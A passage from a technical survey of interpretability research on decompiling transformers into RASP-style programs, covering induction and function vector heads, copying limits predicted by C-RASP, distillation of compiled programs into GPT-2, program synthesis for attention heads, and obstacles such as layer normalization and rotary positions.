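Huang and colleagues decompiled networks with at most four layers, each trained on a single task. A language model has many more layers and learns from billions of words of varied text. Huang and colleagues have not tried their method on one, and Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model from a program.

### The sub-program hypothesis

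Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to be a simple RASP program, because predicting its training text requires grammar and world knowledge as well as many different algorithms. A program has to store a vast number of facts, such as the location of the Colosseum, that it can't derive from a short rule.

Huang and colleagues' weaker hypothesis is that a language model contains separate sub-programs for separate algorithmic tasks, such as copying. If so, researchers should be able to find a small group of components that carries out a short program for one task, and removing the group should break that task. They leave this test to future work. As evidence for the hypothesis, they cite the induction heads found in language models, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it.

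### What induction heads contribute

Researchers first identified induction heads by analyzing the weights of two-layer networks without feed-forward layers. That analysis is much harder in large models, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads there by their behaviour on repeated sequences. A head that meets this definition attends to the same positions as the induction program, but the definition doesn't establish that an earlier head supplies the previous-token mark the program uses.

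Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, not just in literal copying. In-context learning usually means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as "France: Paris, Spain: Madrid, Italy:". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with a rival explanation, function vector heads. The average output of these heads over many prompts for a task encodes the task. Adding that average to the model's activations in a run whose examples have shuffled answers restores most of the model's accuracy.

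Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score heads for induction, they gave the model 50 random tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly each head attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token. To score heads for function vectors, they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average on correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The top 2 percent of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. But the scores are correlated, since the top heads on one score were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

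This correlation matters when researchers remove heads. Yin and Steinhardt removed 1 to 20 percent of the heads by replacing their outputs with their averages, then tested the models on 19 language tasks. Removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads. But when they spared the top function vector heads, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

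Part of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from their measure of in-context learning, which was the difference between a model's prediction error at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew.

Todd, Li and colleagues found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) that the most influential heads attend to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might. But some of these heads did not show the induction pattern on random repeated tokens.

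These results weaken the case for induction as a general explanation of learning from examples. Researchers can write down the induction program exactly, but nobody has given a RASP program for what function vector heads compute. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later fell. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a step toward learning the more complex mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, but they think this is hard to reconcile with the damage from removing function vector heads that score low on induction.

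### Copying, retrieval and the predicted limits

Literal copying is a fairer test of the induction program. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test whether pretraining on huge amounts of text removes the limits predicted by C-RASP, the counting dialect of RASP. C-RASP has programs for some copying and retrieval tasks but not for others. In the examples below, the input is "e a c b a d" and the model must return the token after or before a query token.

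| Task | Example | C-RASP program | Pretrained models, from examples in the prompt | GPT-2 after fine-tuning, on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query occurs once | c > b (after), a (before) | Yes | Fairly good after, worse before | Perfect |
| First of several occurrences | a > c (after), e (before) | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Last of several occurrences | a > d (after), b (before) | No | Poor | Accuracy drops |
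| Copy, all tokens different | forward or backward | Yes | Good forward, worse backward | Perfect |
| Copy, tokens may repeat | forward or backward | No | Nearly perfect forward, worse backward | Accuracy drops |

A C-RASP program can return the token after the first "w" by marking each token that has no earlier copy and then running induction on the marked tokens only. It cannot return the token after the last "w". If it could, then on a string of "w0" and "w1" blocks with filler between them, its output would show which block came last. This is equivalent to finding the last letter other than e in a string of a, b and e, which C-RASP cannot do.

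Veitsman and colleagues tested pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion on strings of 10 to 50 tokens, using 1,500 strings for each length. Every model was better at finding the token after the query than the one before it, and better at copying forward than backward. C-RASP does not predict this, because it has programs for either both directions of each task or neither. The models also copied strings with repeats almost perfectly, though C-RASP has no program for that task, and were poor at finding the first occurrence, for which it does have one.

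The models' success at copying doesn't refute the theory, because the theory concerns inputs longer than those in training, and the pretraining text probably contained many repeated passages of 50 tokens. Veitsman and colleagues did not analyze the pretraining data, so they also asked the models to copy random pseudo-Latin paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Almost all errors began after tokens that had more than one possible successor in the text, where matching a single token does not determine the next one. This is consistent with copying by induction, but it is weaker evidence if most tokens in the paragraphs had several successors, since errors would then often begin after such tokens by chance.

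In a controlled comparison, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on each task, using inputs of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. They counted only runs that had fitted the training data completely. The model was perfect on every task with a C-RASP program and made errors on every task without one. Fine-tuning largely removed the difference between directions.

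Removing induction heads ruined forward copying. Anti-induction heads attend to the earlier occurrence of the token itself and pick up the mark for the token before it, and removing them ruined backward copying. In the fine-tuned models, removing the relevant kind of head brought accuracy to zero, while removing the other kind had no effect. This is the best evidence here for a sub-program in a pretrained model, since a specific kind of head is necessary for the task that its program solves. The experiment doesn't test what the heads read from each other.

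The evidence that pretraining does not remove the limits is strong for this GPT-2 model and weaker for others. The larger models were tested only with prompts, and they date from 2024. The theory covers only absolute position encodings, but Veitsman and colleagues found that small networks with rotary encodings, trained from scratch, also followed its predictions.

### Distilling a RASP program into GPT-2

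If language models don't learn a given program from text, researchers can try to train them to run it and then test whether they learned it. Vergara-Browne and Soto compiled three RASP programs with Tracr and trained GPT-2 Large to imitate the compiled models. The programs count the x's in a string, add two numbers of up to three digits, and check whether each kind of bracket in a string balances by itself.

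Their training loss has three parts. The first rewards correct answers. The second rewards the language model's residual stream after each layer, once multiplied by a learned matrix, for pointing in the same direction as the compiled model's residual stream. The third keeps the language model's predictions on ordinary web text close to what they were before training. At the last supervised layer, they also replaced everything outside the matrix's subspace with values from a different example, so that during training the model had to get its answer from the subspace.

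The models reached 99.9 percent accuracy on brackets, 99.2 percent on counting and 95.0 percent on addition. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same protection for web text reached 100, 99.8 and 99.7 percent. The models' ability to predict other text hardly changed.

Vergara-Browne and Soto read the program's variables from the network by multiplying the residual stream for the string "[(])" by the learned matrix and taking the largest entry in each variable's block. This gave a table of values, such as the number of opening brackets so far. Because the training loss rewarded exactly this readout, the table shows that the training succeeded but not that the model uses every variable. To test use, they added noise to the subspace that holds the answer, which reduced accuracy more than noise in random directions. They ran this noise test only on the bracket task, and they did not swap an intermediate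 variable, such as a bracket count, between two inputs to see whether the answer changed accordingly.

Unfamiliar inputs were a harder test. Some of them are inputs on which the compiled model is always right:

| Test | Compiled model is right | Distilled model (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced string with its last bracket removed | Yes | 96.6 | 75.3 |
| Only x's to count | Yes | 21.9 | 33.3 |
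| Every y replaced with z | Yes | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Sums with carries through every digit | Yes | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| A fourth kind of bracket | No | 99.1 | 84.3 |
| Bracket strings three times as long | No | 98.5 | 88.6 |

The clearest failure is on the counting task. The program ignores every letter except x, so replacing y with z shouldn't matter, but it cut the distilled model's accuracy from 99.2 to 4.6 percent. The model is therefore not running the program on these inputs. Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that the model does not seem to represent the same variables on inputs far from its training data.

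The apparent success on the bracket task doesn't depend on the program. The distilled model got 99.1 percent of strings with a fourth kind of bracket right, even though the compiled model has no variables for that kind. In the test with the last bracket removed, the right answer is always "no", so a model that leans towards "no" would also do well.

### Programs for single attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, looked for programs inside models that had not been prepared for the purpose. They extracted the attention patterns of every head in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama, Llama-3B and BERT, a bidirectional model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of each head's strongest weights, and it wrote a Python function to predict the head's pattern from the text alone. After one round of corrections, they had 1,664 programs, one for each head.

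A program's score was its overlap with the head's real attention pattern. This is the sum of the smaller of the two weights at each position, divided by the sum of the larger. If a head puts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens and the program puts all its weight on the first, the program scores 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. The same one-line program scores 0.90 on a head that puts 0.95 of its weight on the first token.

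For each head, Hayes and colleagues also searched the whole library for the best match. The best match scored 69 percent on average in GPT-2, 74 in TinyLlama and 79 in Llama-3B, and lower in BERT. It differed from the program that Claude had written for that head in 95.8 percent of GPT-2's heads and 99.9 percent of TinyLlama's. This could mean that many heads share a few simple patterns, as we would hope if models reuse primitives. It also means that the fit comes partly from picking the best of many candidates after seeing the head.

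They then replaced the heads' attention patterns with the programs' patterns, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 percent. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000 percent by the time 5 to 10 percent of the heads were replaced.

Deleting the heads is a more informative comparison. In TinyLlama, deleting heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs until about a quarter were gone. Hayes and colleagues think the earliest heads are mostly attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token and contribute almost nothing. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the models kept most of their accuracy with 30 to 40 percent of their heads replaced by programs, but deletion was nearly as harmless until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about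 a third in TinyLlama. For those heads, the benchmarks don't distinguish a correct program from no head at all. The programs did better than deletion once the replacements reached heads that the tasks depend on.

The method explains less than a RASP program would. Each function describes where one head attends, but the network still computes what the head copies. The functions use only the input text, not the outputs of other heads, so this experiment doesn't test whether the heads compose.

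### Obstacles to decompiling a language model

The translation into D-RASP, Huang and colleagues' dialect of RASP, is exact only if a constant can replace the divisor in layer normalization. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues made this replacement in all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Replacing every divisor at once ruins the model, so they replaced the divisors one at a time and fine-tuned in between, for 300 to 800 steps in total.

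On held-out web text, the prediction error of the largest model, GPT-2 XL, was 2.51 without normalization, compared with 2.48 for a copy fine-tuned with normalization. More fine-tuning did not close such gaps. On a second collection of text, the error rose from 2.44 to 130.2, apparently because the model was far too confident on a few sequences. On the sequences whose tokens all occur in the fine-tuning text, the error was 2.40, compared with 2.37 for the original.

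Direct logit attribution, a common interpretability tool, estimates how much each head adds directly to the score of the next token. Removing normalization from GPT-2 Small also reduced the tool's average error from 49 percent of the true effect to zero. Attribution patching did not improve, though many researchers had expected it to.

GPT-2 also uses absolute positions, so versions of it fine-tuned to work without normalization meet the conditions for Huang and colleagues' translation. But the resulting program would describe the fine-tuned model, and Baroni and colleagues warn that that model's internals are similar but not identical to the original's.

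**Position encodings.** Many current models, including Llama, use rotary positions, so their vectors lack the separate position part that the D-RASP translation needs. The attention score for two tokens depends on the distance between them, so a program would need a different token-by-token matrix for every distance, or a new kind of selector. Huang and colleagues have not extended their method to such models.

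The exact D-RASP program grows exponentially with the number of layers. The program for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would have about $2\times10^{17}$ variables. Staged pruning avoids writing out all of these variables, but Huang and colleagues have tried it only on networks of up to four layers.

Individual lines of the program would also grow. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a selector that compares tokens with tokens has about 2.5 billion values. That is too many to inspect by eye unless a library entry can replace them.

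Several features can share a direction in a network's activations. D-RASP avoids this problem where it can by expressing variables in terms of tokens and positions, whatever directions the network uses to store them. It cannot do this when a feed-forward layer's output passes through an attention head into another feed-forward layer, because the variable then stays in the network's own coordinates. Huang and colleagues did not encounter this case in their small networks, but it is probably common in a model with dozens of layers. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break such vectors into many rarely active features, but Huang and colleagues' method does not include one. Vergara-Browne and Soto recovered readable variables from GPT-2 Large with a single matrix, but only because they had trained the model to store them in a form that the matrix could read.
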